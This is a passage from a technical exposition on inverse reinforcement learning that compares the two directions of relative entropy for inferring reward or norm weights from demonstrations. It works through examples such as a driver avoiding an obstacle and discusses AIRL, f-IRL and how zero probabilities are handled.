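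β(1 − 2w₁) = log 4 ≈ 1.386

With β = 2, this gives w₁ = 0.15, and with β = 10, it gives w₁ = 0.43. The record determines only the product on the left, so the observer has to know or assume β to find w₁. If β is below 1.386, no non-negative weights that sum to one can match the record. For example, with β = 1, the best fit is w₁ = 0, and the model takes action a only 73% of the time.

Two policies can have the same average feature values and still behave differently. Suppose a courier can arrive on time, one minute late or two minutes late, and lateness in minutes is the only feature. The courier arrives on time for half of the deliveries and two minutes late for the other half, an average of one minute late. A Boltzmann model matches this average with a weight of zero, which makes all three arrivals equally likely. The relative entropy is still log 1.5, or 0.405, and no other weight makes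 it lower.

### Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning

The courier's policy has an entropy of log 2, and the fitted model has an entropy of log 3. The difference is again log 1.5. This is a general result. Let q be any distribution with the same average features as the model. Since log model(a) is a weighted sum of features plus a constant, it has the same average under q as under the model, and so

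D(q‖model) = entropy of the model − entropy of q

Relative entropy is never negative, so among all distributions that match the observed average features, the fitted model has the most entropy. This gives a second argument for the method, which doesn't depend on likelihood. An observer who knows only those averages has no grounds for predicting anything more specific than the model does.

Ziebart, Maas, Bagnell and Dey applied this principle to whole sequences of actions in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008). In their model, if every action has a predictable result, the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as fitting rewards by likelihood.

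This formula can give the wrong probabilities when chance affects the outcome. Suppose an agent can accept a reward of 0 or toss a fair coin for +2 or −2. If we multiply the exponential of each path's reward by the probability of the coin's result, the sure option has a weight of 1, winning has ½e² = 3.69 and losing has ½e⁻² = 0.07. The agent would then gamble 79% of the time, although both options have the same expected reward. The formula also implies that an agent who gambles wins 98% of the time.

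Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey addressed this problem in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010). Causal entropy measures the randomness of each action given only what has happened before it, and excludes the randomness of the environment. Maximising it for given average costs gives the soft-optimal policy. In the coin example, that policy compares expected rewards and chooses each option half the time.

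With a soft-optimal model, cost matching extends to whole tasks. Let Fᵢ be the expected discounted total of feature i under a policy. The derivative of the relative entropy between trajectories with respect to wᵢ is

β [Fᵢ(observed) − Fᵢ(model)]

Chen and colleagues give the corresponding result for any differentiable reward function, with the gradient of the reward in place of the features. This gradient is exact, unlike the one in the norm-weight algorithm. A soft-optimal policy maximises expected reward plus the entropy bonus, so a small change in the policy has no first-order effect on that total, and only the direct effect of the weights on the costs remains.

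In the version of the driver's task with a possible second delivery, the driver breaks norm 1 an average of 1.12 times a day and norm 2 an average of 0.28 times. If β = 1 and the weights don't have to sum to one, w₁ = 0.223 and w₂ = 1.609 match both averages. The soft-optimal policy then takes action a with probability 0.8 at each choice, as observed.

This result also simplifies the computation. Many methods alternate between adjusting the rewards and re-solving the whole task for the best policy. Chen and colleagues note that the likelihood gradient allows a single loop that alternates one round of policy improvement with one adjustment of the rewards. They also show that several methods with different-looking objectives maximise the likelihood, sometimes with an added regularisation term. Their own algorithm limits the size of each adjustment so that the likelihood never falls, provided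 the policy for each reward function is computed exactly.

Boularias, Kober and Peters's *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011) uses relative entropy for a different comparison, despite its title. It minimises D(model‖baseline), the relative entropy from the model's distribution over trajectories to that of a baseline policy. The demonstrations only constrain the model's average features to be close to the observed ones. For the driver, with a uniform baseline and an exact constraint, the solution takes *a* with probability 0.8. Its relative entropy to the baseline is 0.193, while the relative entropy from the observed policy to the model is zero.

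The two approaches are related. The solution multiplies each trajectory's baseline probability by an exponential of its weighted features. If the baseline makes all trajectories equally likely, staying close to it means having high entropy. When the constraint is exact, the fitted weights are also the maximum likelihood weights for that family of distributions. But D(model‖baseline) is not the model-to-observed divergence, and evidence about one does not apply to the other.

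### Relative entropy as lost value

For a soft-optimal model, the relative entropy also measures how much the demonstrator appears to lose by not following the model policy. Let G(π) be the soft return of a policy π, which is its expected discounted reward plus the entropy bonus. The soft regret of π is the difference between the highest possible soft return and G(π). Tran and colleagues prove that, for β = 1, the soft regret is the relative entropy from π to the soft-optimal policy in each state, weighted by how often π visits that state. For any β,

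G(soft-optimal) − G(π) = (1/β) Σ ρ(s) D(π(· | s)‖soft-optimal(· | s))

where ρ(s) is the occupancy of s under π. Tran and colleagues use occupancies that sum to one, which multiplies both sides by 1 − γ.

The proof takes a few lines. Let V(s) be the highest soft return from state s onwards. Taking the logarithm of the soft-optimal policy's formula and rearranging gives the reward for any action:

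−c(s, a) = (1/β) log soft-optimal(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The entropy bonus of π adds −(1/β) log π(a | s) for action a. The two logarithms combine into −(1/β) log(π(a | s)/soft-optimal(a | s)), whose average over the actions of π is −1/β times the relative entropy in that state. When we sum the remaining terms along a trajectory, with discounting, each expected V(s′) cancels with the V(s) of the next step. This leaves only V at the initial state, and its average is the highest possible soft return.

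The driver's single choice provides a check. With weights (0.3, 0.7) and β = 2, the observed policy has an expected cost of 0.380 and an entropy bonus of 0.250, so its soft return is −0.130. The highest possible soft return is −0.114. The difference is 0.015, half the relative entropy of 0.031.

Minimising D(observed‖model) therefore means choosing the weights under which the demonstrator's behaviour comes closest to achieving the best possible soft return. This also gives a reason to weight the mismatch in each state by how often the demonstrator faced that choice, since the mismatch would have lowered the demonstrator's soft return each time.

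The identity predates its 2026 proof in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour derive it there for tasks with a fixed number of steps and credit the result on soft suboptimality to Mei and colleagues (2020). Because the identity holds for any policy π, it does not by itself settle which direction of the divergence an observer should use. Tran and colleagues put the learned policy first and the policy that is soft-optimal for the true rewards second, so their divergence measures what the learned policy loses rather than what the demonstrator appears to lose.

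For a Boltzmann policy built on ordinary optimal costs, the identity is only approximate. The costs L(s, a) assume that the agent will choose the cheapest action at every later step, while the Boltzmann policy randomises at every step. If we repeat the proof with L, the terms from one step no longer cancel with those from the next. Each later state s leaves behind a gap of

g(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(−β(L(s, a) − min L(s, a′)))

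where the minimum is over actions a′. This gap is zero if there is only one action, and it is largest, at 1/β times the logarithm of the number of actions, if all actions cost the same. In the earlier example with two doors and β = 1, the gap is 0 in the room with one exit and log 10, about 2.3, in the room with ten. It is exactly the bonus that a soft-optimal agent counts and a Boltzmann agent ignores.

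The identity is still exact for a single decision, because there are no later states. In longer tasks the error depends on the weights and on which states the demonstrator visits, so minimising the relative entropy may not give the same weights as minimising the soft regret. A large β reduces the error. In Kasenberg and Scheutz's GridWorld, with four actions and β = 150, it is at most 0.009 per state.

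### Likelihood and the min-max problem

Another family of methods sets up inverse reinforcement learning as a contest. One side chooses a policy with the highest soft return for the current rewards. The other chooses rewards that make the gap between this policy and the demonstrator as small as possible. In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's notation, adapted slightly, the min-max loss for a reward function r is

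(highest soft return under r) − (average total reward of the recorded trajectories under r)

They identify this as the basis of both maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning and generative adversarial imitation learning. The latter is a popular method that trains a policy against a network trained to distinguish the policy's behavior from the demonstrator's.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the min-max problem and maximum likelihood are equivalent with unlimited demonstrations. The proof requires a soft-optimal model policy, a fixed number of steps and bounded rewards, but it allows infinite state and action spaces. Under these conditions, the min-max loss is 1/β times the expected negative log-likelihood (their β is the reciprocal of the one used here), so the same rewards minimise both. Reward functions that predict the same policy count as one in the theorem.

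The demonstrator does not have to be soft-optimal for any of the candidate rewards. If none of them reproduces the observed policy, both methods still choose the rewards with the smallest relative entropy from the observed trajectories to the model's.

With a finite record, the two objectives can differ. For each recorded trajectory,

min-max loss + Σ δₜ = (1/β) × negative log-likelihood

where δₜ = V(sₜ₊₁) − Σ T(s′ | sₜ, aₜ) V(s′). The correction δₜ measures luck: how much better the state that the demonstrator reached is than the average result of the same action. There is a similar term for the starting state. Luck averages out over unlimited data, so the correction disappears in the population. It is also zero if the starting state is fixed and every action has a predictable result, and the two methods then agree on any finite record.

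A second part of the theorem covers an observer who fits a policy directly, without a reward function. Any policy p whose probabilities are bounded away from zero is the soft-optimal policy for the rewards (1/β) log p(a | s). V is then zero in every state and the luck terms vanish even in a random environment, so fitting policies by maximum likelihood is equivalent to solving the min-max problem over rewards of this form. The weights found earlier for the driver's two deliveries are an example, since 0.223 is −log 0.8 and 1.609 is −log 0.2. They reproduce the policy exactly but contain no more information than it does.

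The correction can make the likelihood much harder to maximise. For a fixed policy, the soft return is a linear function of the rewards plus an entropy term that doesn't depend on them. The highest soft return is the maximum of these functions over all policies, so it is convex. Subtracting the recorded rewards, which are linear, leaves the min-max loss convex. The luck term subtracts an average of V over possible next states, which can destroy convexity because V is also convex.

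Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct a small example with β = 1 and two states, x and y. The agent starts in x. Action a leads to y, while b leads to x or y with equal probability. The first action earns nothing. On the second and last step, action a earns θₓ in x or θᵧ in y, and b earns nothing. The record contains a single trajectory, in which the demonstrator took b, reached y and then took a. They calculate the negative log-likelihood for two pairs of rewards and for the midpoint between them. The identity above splits each value into its two parts:

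| θₓ, θᵧ | Min-max loss | Luck term | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4 | 0.346 | 0.946 | 1.292 |
| −1, 3 (midpoint) | 0.275 | 1.368 | 1.643 |
| −4, 2 | 0.426 | 1.054 | 1.480 |

The midpoint has the lowest min-max loss of the three but the worst fit by likelihood. An observer who starts at (−4, 2) and moves straight towards the better-fitting (2, 4) has to pass through weights that fit worse than the starting point.

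The luck term here is half the difference between V(y) and V(x). Moving from the first row to the midpoint lowers V(y) by about 1 but V(x) by about 1.8, so y becomes more attractive relative to x. That makes b a worse gamble and the demonstrator's first action harder to explain. Moving from the midpoint to the last row lowers V(y) by almost 1 again, but V(x) by only about 0.3. V(x) is already close to 0 at the midpoint, and it can't fall below 0 because the agent can always take b and earn nothing.

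This example shows that the likelihood can be non-convex, but not how often this causes problems in practice. The record is an extreme case because it contains only one trajectory. If it contained a second trajectory in which b led to x, the two luck terms would cancel. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also show that the likelihood remains convex when the starting state is random, as long as the later transitions are predictable.

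Still, some convergence results for maximum likelihood methods assume the convexity that the example rules out. *BiCQL-ML* (Park, 2025) assumes that the log-likelihood is concave in the reward parameters, or equivalently that the negative log-likelihood is convex. This holds for a soft-optimal model with linear rewards and deterministic transitions, but it may fail when transitions are random.

The min-max problem avoids the difficulty, but its loss depends on the rewards the demonstrator happened to collect, so good and bad luck add noise to the estimated weights. The likelihood, by contrast, depends only on how probable the recorded actions were in the states where the demonstrator took them. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect maximum likelihood to make better use of the data in random environments when the model is correct. They leave open whether any computationally practical method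 can match that accuracy.

An observer who knows the transition probabilities can calculate how often the estimated observed policy would reach each state, instead of counting recorded visits. The soft-regret identity then applies directly to that policy. The objective is β times the difference between the highest soft return and the observed policy's soft return, and it is convex when the rewards are linear in the weights. This calculation requires an estimate of the observed policy in every state it can reach, including states the demonstrator never visited. The norm-weight algorithm also calculates its expectation from known transition probabilities, but it uses ordinary optimal costs, so this convexity guarantee does not apply to it.

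## The case for measuring from the model to the observed policy

Maximum likelihood penalises a model heavily for ruling out something the demonstrator did, but much less for predicting things the demonstrator avoids. Minimising D(model‖observed) reverses this priority. An observer may want that when no choice of weights can reproduce all of the behaviour, because leaving out some of what the demonstrator does can be safer than adding something the demonstrator would never do.

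Arenz and Neumann (2020), in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, point out that the direction of the relative entropy makes no difference if the model can match the demonstrator exactly. If it can't, maximising the likelihood of every demonstration may put most of the model's probability on behaviour that nobody demonstrated. Measuring from the model to the observed policy gives less varied behaviour but avoids anything very different from the demonstrations.

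### A driver and an obstacle

*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke et al., 2019) describes a racing driver who sometimes steers left around an obstacle and sometimes right. If a learner can only choose one average steering angle, with fixed random variation around it, the angle that best fits both manoeuvres by maximum likelihood steers the car straight into the obstacle.

An observer who infers weights can run into the same problem. Suppose a driver passes an obstacle on the left 49% of the time, passes it on the right 49% of the time and hits it 2% of the time. The model's only feature is the car's position, which is −1 on the left, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right, and the reward is w times the position. With β = 1, the probabilities of left, collision and right are proportional to exp(−w), 1 and exp(w). A positive w means the driver prefers the right, and a negative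 w means the driver prefers the left. No value of w makes the collision less likely than both alternatives.

| Weight | Left | Collision | Right | D(observed‖model) | D(model‖observed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.1 | 0.879 | 0.108 | 0.013 | 1.451 | 0.647 |
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.321 | 0.681 |
| 2.1 | 0.013 | 0.108 | 0.879 | 1.451 | 0.647 |

The driver's average position is zero, so matching the average gives w = 0. This minimises D(observed‖model), but the model then hits the obstacle a third of the time. D(model‖observed) has two equal minima, near w = 2.1 and w = −2.1, where the model nearly always passes on the same side. It still hits the obstacle 11% of the time, more than five times as often as the driver. Gradient descent reaches the minimum on the side where it starts. If it starts at exactly w = 0, it doesn't move, because that point is a local maximum.

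A mode is a peak in a distribution, and this driver's policy has two. Researchers call D(observed‖model) mode-covering because minimising it favours models that give some probability to every peak. They call D(model‖observed) mode-seeking because minimising it favours models that concentrate on one or a few peaks and give little probability to the gaps between them.

The difference comes from the collision terms. At w = 0, the collision contributes (1/3) log(0.333/0.02) = 0.938 to D(model‖observed), which is more than the total, but 0.02 log(0.02/0.333) = −0.056 to D(observed‖model). The model's excess collisions raise D(observed‖model) only by taking probability away from the other two outcomes.

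A simulation in *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) shows the same insensitivity. It compares a bell-shaped base distribution with two policies. Both have drifted slightly, and one has also moved 5% of its probability to a new peak six standard deviations away. The new peak raised D(base‖policy) only from 0.043 to 0.094, but it raised D(policy‖base) from 0.043 to 0.745. Moving the peak further away had almost no effect on D(base‖policy), while D(policy‖base) grew with the square of the distance.

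In the obstacle example, the two directions give different weights only because collisions are rare. If the driver hit the obstacle in more than about 2.4% of passes and split the others evenly, the two minima of D(model‖observed) would merge at w = 0, and both directions would give the same weight. If the driver hit it once in a thousand passes, those minima would be near ±6.2, and the model would hit it about 0.2% of the time. D(observed‖model) would still give w = 0 and a collision in one pass out of three.

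The disagreement would also disappear if the model had a second feature for hitting the obstacle. A collision cost of log(0.49/0.02) = 3.2 and w = 0 reproduce the driver's behaviour exactly, so both divergences are zero. More generally, a small divergence in either direction rules out large errors of both kinds. Pinsker's inequality states that, for every outcome x,

|P(x) − Q(x)| ≤ √(D(P‖Q)/2)

If the divergence is 0.02, no probability is off by more than 0.1. This holds for both D(target‖model) and D(model‖target), because the size of the gap between two probabilities does not depend on their order. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training a class of generative models, however, presents the guarantee as one that D(target‖model) offers and reward maximisation through reverse KL does not. The two directions lead to different kinds of error only when the model cannot get close to the target.

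The safer model is also more misleading for an observer who wants to know what the driver cares about. The driver has no preference between left and right, and w = 0 represents this correctly, whereas w = 2.1 makes the model favour the right by about 67 to 1. The safety argument is therefore about how a system should act when its model is too simple, and gives little reason to trust the weights. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) recommends mode-seeking for a similar purpose, imitating some aspects of the demonstrations perfectly while discarding others.

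### The need for the demonstrator's probabilities

Samples of the demonstrator's actions are enough for maximum likelihood, but D(model‖observed) also requires their probabilities, which appear in its gradient. For a single decision, with a Boltzmann model and costs fᵢ(a),

∂D(model‖observed)/∂wᵢ = β Cov[fᵢ(a), log(observed(a)/model(a))]

where the covariance is under the model's distribution. Replacing the logarithm of the ratio with the ratio itself gives the gradient in the opposite direction, and the covariance then simplifies to the familiar difference between the observed and predicted averages.

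In *f-IRL*, Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) derive a formula of this kind for whole tasks. It compares how often the demonstrator and a soft-optimal model visit each state, and covers a family of divergences that includes both directions. They note that with the model-to-observed direction, someone who specifies the desired behaviour by hand needs only relative probabilities, because multiplying all the observed probabilities by a constant only adds a constant to their logarithms, which doesn't affect the covariance.

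When an observer works from a record, a single action missing from it makes D(model‖observed) infinite for every Boltzmann model, so the observer cannot use the divergence to rank the weights. This would happen with Kasenberg and Scheutz's observed policy in any recorded state where the demonstrator did not try every action.

Smoothing removes the zeros by adding a small number to each count, but the result can depend on the number chosen. Suppose the observer sees the driver pass the obstacle 50 times on each side and never hit it.

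| Added to each count | Weight that minimises D(model‖observed) | Model's collision probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | ±6.2 | 0.2% |
| 1 | ±3.5 | 3% |
| 3 | 0 | 33% |

The record is the same in every row. D(observed‖model) gives w = 0 for all three, and also with no smoothing at all.

More data would narrow the range but would not remove the problem. Ke and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions, no finite sample can establish which actions the demonstrator might take, so the only guaranteed upper bound on D(model‖observed) is infinity. They suggest adding noise to both distributions to keep the divergence finite, and using outside knowledge, such as the fact that the demonstrator avoids obstacles, as a separate penalty. For the driver, this penalty would be the missing collision feature, which would make the choice of direction irrelevant.

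In longer tasks, the model may also reach states that don't appear in the record. Ke and colleagues propose asking the demonstrator what to do in those states. This works if the demonstrator is available and can answer reliably, but not if the observer has only the record.

The gradient of D(model‖observed) is also more complicated, because changing the weights changes which states count toward the divergence. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) works out this effect for language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An early token changes the context for all later ones, so its share of the gradient must include the later log ratios. The paper finds that a common training method leaves those later terms out. D(observed‖model) avoids this complication.

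### Estimating the ratio with a classifier

An observer can directly estimate the ratio of the demonstrator's probabilities to the model's, without estimating the demonstrator's probabilities themselves. The best-known method for this is adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

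The observer lets the current model policy act, collects the resulting state-action pairs and mixes them with an equal number from the demonstrator's record. A classifier then learns to tell the two sources apart. Let C(s, a) be the probability it gives that a pair came from the demonstrator. Arenz and Neumann explain that, for the best possible classifier,

log(C(s, a)/(1 − C(s, a))) = log(observed occupancy of (s, a)/model occupancy of (s, a))

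with both occupancies scaled to sum to one. The average of this log ratio over the model's own pairs is −D(model‖observed). A reinforcement learning algorithm that treats the log ratio as a reward and changes the policy in small steps will therefore reduce the divergence.

At w = 0 in the obstacle example, the best classifier assigns a probability of 0.02/(0.02 + 0.333) = 0.057 that a collision came from the driver, and the log ratio is −2.81. For a pass on either side, the probability is 0.595 and the log ratio is 0.385. The log ratios average −0.681 over the three outcomes, which is the negative of the divergence in the first table.

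The problem of zeros remains. If the model does something that never appears in the record, a perfect classifier for those data would give it a log ratio of minus infinity. A real classifier gives a finite number that depends on its design and training time. This is in effect smoothing, but it is harder to inspect than a number added to each count. Arenz and Neumann warn that the ratio is hard to estimate in large problems, especially in areas that the model or the demonstrator doesn't visit.

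An ordinary classifier also has little to say about rewards. Once the model matches the demonstrator, the two sources are indistinguishable and the log ratio is zero everywhere. AIRL gets around this by giving the classifier a special form:

C(s, a) = exp(f(s, a))/(exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s))

The log ratio is then f(s, a) − log π(a | s). The policy π is already known, so the classifier only has to learn f. Maximising the total of f − log π is the same as maximising f plus an entropy bonus, so the model is the soft-optimal policy for the reward function f with β = 1. After training, f is the estimate of what the demonstrator wants.

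In a single decision, the best f is the logarithm of the observed probabilities. As with the driver's two deliveries, such a reward reproduces the policy but adds nothing to it. *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Distribution Matching*, a short undated paper, warns that such a reward may fail when the environment changes, because it only rewards the agent for following the old policy. AIRL therefore has a version whose reward depends only on the state. The derivation assumes that every action has a predictable result. The same paper proposes a related method that also minimises D(model‖observed), and reports that in preliminary maze experiments the learned reward still led to the desired behaviour after the maze changed.

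Researchers disagree about which divergence AIRL minimises. Fu, Luo and Levine presented it as a form of maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which would make it observed-to-model. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, derived the model-to-observed objective from the classifier's log ratio. Arenz and Neumann also classify AIRL as model-to-observed. They show that its gradient is guaranteed to agree with the maximum likelihood gradient only once the model matches the demonstrator perfectly, when both divergences are zero. Ni and colleagues describe AIRL as a biased approximation to the observed-to-model direction, and reject the claim that it minimises the model-to-observed divergence between state occupancies. Ghasemipour and colleagues' derivation is for state-action pairs, so the two papers are not describing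 quite the same quantity. Either way, AIRL's successes and failures are weak evidence about which direction to use.

Peschl (2021), in *Training for Implicit Norms in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used AIRL to learn norms. The setting is a simulated burning warehouse in which a robot's main goal is to spend as much time as possible on one tile. Lost workers wander around the building, and the robot can save them by moving onto their positions within 100 steps. Ten human demonstrations show the robot heading for the workers and ignoring the tile. The agent then maximises

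λ(f − log π) + (1 − λ) × (reward for the main goal)

where f comes from the AIRL classifier. With λ = 0.1, the agent learned to save workers and still spend time on the tile. Peschl describes these results as preliminary.

Unlike Kasenberg and Scheutz's algorithm, this method doesn't need a list of candidate norms, but it also doesn't produce norm weights. The function f is a neural network that scores the demonstrated behaviour as a whole. The designer chooses λ, so the demonstrations don't determine how much saving people should count against the main goal. Peschl also assumed that the demonstrated norms never conflict and left conflicting norms to later work.

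### Tests of the two directions

Ke and colleagues tested mode-seeking on two small problems with several modes. In one, the demonstrator chooses action a or b with equal probability and never chooses c. One candidate policy always takes a, another always takes b, and a third mixes a and b but sometimes takes c. Minimizing D(model‖observed) selected a single action, and minimizing D(observed‖model) selected the mixture. The choice of candidates guaranteed this result. A policy that takes only a or only b gives the other action no probability, which makes D(observed‖model) infinite. The mixture makes D(model‖observed) infinite because it sometimes takes c, which the demonstrator never does.

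The second problem is a three-by-three grid with an undesirable centre cell, random errors in movement and a demonstrator who uses more than one route. Ke and colleagues calculated the exact divergences for every policy in the class. Minimising D(model‖observed) gave a policy that follows one of the demonstrated routes, while minimising D(observed‖model) gave one that falls between them and is unsafe. They found the same pattern when they trained policies by gradient descent.

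Their larger experiments, on six simulated control tasks, don't test this argument because the demonstrations came from trained policies with only one mode. The researchers also had to mix in the task's true reward, with a weight of 0.2, to get reliable results. They compared their model-to-observed method with generative adversarial imitation learning, which minimises a symmetric measure called the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Their method scored higher on three tasks and about the same on the other three.

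Ghasemipour and colleagues compared the two directions. They wanted to know why adversarial methods do so much better than behavioural cloning, which fits a policy directly to the recorded actions by maximum likelihood. One explanation was that AIRL is mode-seeking. To test this, they built FAIRL, a version of AIRL that uses the observed-to-model direction and differs only in the reward it calculates from the classifier. They trained all three methods on four simulated robots, using 4, 16 or 32 demonstrations and three runs of each. The table gives the average scores with the fewest and the most demonstrations, when each policy takes its most likely action.

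| Robot | Demonstrations | Behavioural cloning | AIRL (model-to-observed) | FAIRL (observed-to-model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −62 | 8,043 | 7,924 |
| HalfCheetah | 32 | 872 | 8,347 | 8,302 |
| Ant | 4 | 82 | 6,024 | 6,607 |
| Ant | 32 | 147 | 5,984 | 6,365 |
| Walker | 4 | 1,804 | 3,979 | 4,297 |
| Walker | 32 | 726 | 4,433 | 4,807 |
| Hopper | 4 | 1,435 | 3,393 | 3,379 |
| Hopper | 32 | 2,253 | 3,425 | 3,428 |

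Both adversarial methods scored far above behavioural cloning, so mode-seeking does not explain the gain. When actions were sampled from the policies, FAIRL had a higher average score than AIRL in all twelve comparisons. Ghasemipour and colleagues caution that, with enough tuning, either method can beat the other.

They credit the gain to matching the states as well as the actions. The relative entropy between two occupancies splits into two parts:

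D(observed pairs‖model pairs) = D(observed states‖model states) + average of D(observed‖model) over the observed states

Behavioural cloning minimises only the second part. Its objective gives the policy no incentive to return if small errors take it into unfamiliar states. The adversarial methods also compare states, so they must run the policy in the simulator. The demonstrations again came from trained policies, and Ghasemipour and colleagues say a proper test of mode-seeking would need demonstrators with several modes.

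FAIRL is also an imperfect substitute for minimising D(observed‖model). If h is the classifier's log ratio, its reward is −h exp(h), which averages to −D(observed‖model) under the model. But the reward depends on the policy, and a reinforcement learning algorithm that treats it as fixed does not follow the gradient of the divergence. At w = 0 in the obstacle example, the reward would be 0.17 for a collision and −0.57 for a pass on either side. A learner free to change all three probabilities would make a collision more likely, which increases D(observed‖model).

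Ni and colleagues offer a better comparison for reward inference because they adjust the reward using a gradient derived for each divergence. In their benchmark tests, they mixed in the demonstrator's trajectories to speed up learning, which biases the gradient until the two distributions match. The next table gives average scores with a single demonstration, as a fraction of the demonstrator's score.

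| Robot | Behavioural cloning | Observed-to-model | Model-to-observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Walker | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Ant | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.63 |

Direction mattered only for Ant, where the observed-to-model method did better. With four demonstrations, its lead shrank to 0.83 against 0.82. These results support Ghasemipour and colleagues' conclusion without relying on FAIRL, but they too come from three runs with demonstrations from trained policies. The scores also measure the learned behaviour, not the accuracy of the inferred rewards.

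In recent experiments with language models, researchers mostly use relative entropy to train models rather than to infer reward or norm weights from behaviour. They train a model to earn a reward and penalise it for drifting from a reference policy, such as an earlier version of itself. They can also compute the reference policy's probability for any token, whereas an observer with a finite record of a demonstrator's behaviour can't compute the demonstrator's probabilities.

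*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) compares the two directions directly. Penalising D(earlier policy‖new policy) made learning steadier, but final performance was consistently lower than with D(new policy‖earlier policy). According to the paper, covering everything the earlier policy did made the new one too cautious to find better responses. That is a drawback when the aim is to improve on the earlier policy, but an observer trying to explain a demonstrator does not have that aim.

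Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, chose the mode-covering direction to keep rare but useful tokens such as "wait" and "however". They build the reference by removing the least likely tokens from the model's own distribution and rescaling the rest, then penalise D(reference‖model) for certain rare tokens that training would otherwise suppress. Their method averaged 60.17% on five mathematics benchmarks, 2.66 percentage points above earlier methods, though this gain reflects the whole method and not only the direction. The reference gives the removed tokens zero probability, so without smoothing D(model‖reference) would be infinite, as D(model‖observed) is when the observer's record is missing an action the model might take.

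## What to do when the model gives an observed action zero probability

The relative entropy from the observed policy to the model, D(observed‖model), is infinite if the demonstrator ever takes an action to which the model assigns zero probability.

### Where the zeros come from

An optimal policy gives zero probability to all but the cheapest actions, which amounts to assuming that the demonstrator never makes a mistake.

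Hard constraints also produce zeros. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) gives the example of a general driving model that allows speeds of up to 500 km/h and accelerations of up to 12 m/s². For a particular car and road, the speed limit might be 100 km/h and the engine might be unable to deliver more than 4 m/s². The model then gives zero probability to exceeding either limit, although a driver can still break the speed limit.

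Rounding can create unintended zeros. A Boltzmann policy gives every action a positive probability in exact arithmetic, but standard double precision rounds exp(x) to zero when x is below about −745. With β = 150, this happens to any action whose violation cost is about 5 above the lowest. Violation costs can differ by that much because a norm that the agent breaks forever adds 10 times its weight when γ = 0.9. In single precision, which is common for neural networks, a difference of 0.7 is enough.

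The cure for rounding is to calculate the logarithm of the probability directly:

log model(a) = −βL(a) − log Σ exp(−βL(a′))

The program first subtracts the lowest cost from every cost, so that at least one term in the sum equals 1. An action whose cost is 5 above the lowest then has a log probability of about −750, which a computer can store. This doesn't change the model. The other two kinds of zero are part of the model, and the observer has to decide how to handle them.

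### How one contrary action decides the weights

The driver stopped in the cycle lane (a) on eight deliveries and parked further away (b) on two. If the observer assumes an optimal policy that chooses evenly between tied actions, the model gives b zero probability when w₁ is below 0.5 and a zero probability when w₁ is above 0.5. The relative entropy is therefore infinite everywhere except at w₁ = 0.5, where it is 0.193. Minimising it selects w₁ = 0.5, which treats the two actions as equally good, although the driver chose a four times as often as b.

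More data doesn't help. If the driver had taken a 999 times and b once, weights that make the two actions tie would have a relative entropy of 0.685, close to the maximum for an even split, but still lower than that of any other weights. Inferring a tie is correct if the driver is truly optimal, but it is a poor conclusion if the driver was distracted once.

In a longer record, the relative entropy may be infinite for every value of w₁. Suppose that on some streets, stopping in the cycle lane blocks it for twice as long and carries a penalty of 2w₁. The two actions are then tied at w₁ = 1/3 on those streets and at w₁ = 1/2 on the others. If the driver took both actions on both kinds of street, every value of w₁ gives some observed action zero probability. The objective then cannot rank the values, even though some of them predict the driver much better than others.

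### Using a Boltzmann policy

Kasenberg and Scheutz's Boltzmann policy keeps the relative entropy finite for all weights. The next table gives D(observed‖model) for the driver's choice.

| w₁ | β = 2 | β = 10 | β = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.031 | 0.318 | 11.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.193 |
| 0.7 | 0.511 | 2.718 | 47.5 |

The weight 0.3 fits better than the tie when β = 2, but worse when β = 10. With w₁ = 0.3, b is 0.4 worse than a, yet the driver took b on a fifth of deliveries. Once β is large, each further unit of β therefore adds about 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 to the relative entropy. A Boltzmann policy with a large β thus keeps most of the effect of the infinite penalty, but as a steep slope. The best weight is always on the correct side of the tie, though it moves towards 0.5 as β grows.

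Gradient descent can use the slope to find better weights. When w₁ + w₂ = 1, the relative entropy changes with w₁ at the rate 2β(0.8 − p), where p is the model's probability of a. At w₁ = 0.3 and β = 150, this rate is −60, so the algorithm raises w₁. The factor of β also explains why Kasenberg and Scheutz had to reduce the step size when they increased β. With the same step size, each update would have been proportionally larger and could have overshot the minimum.

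### Mixing in random actions

Another remedy keeps the optimal policy but assumes that the demonstrator picks an action at random a fraction ε of the time, so every action has nonzero probability. With two actions and w₁ below one half, the model assigns probability 1 − ε/2 to a and ε/2 to b.

| Random share ε | w₁ below 0.5 | w₁ = 0.5 | w₁ above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.563 | 0.193 | 3.739 |
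| 0.1 | 0.140 | 0.193 | 1.906 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.193 | 0.832 |

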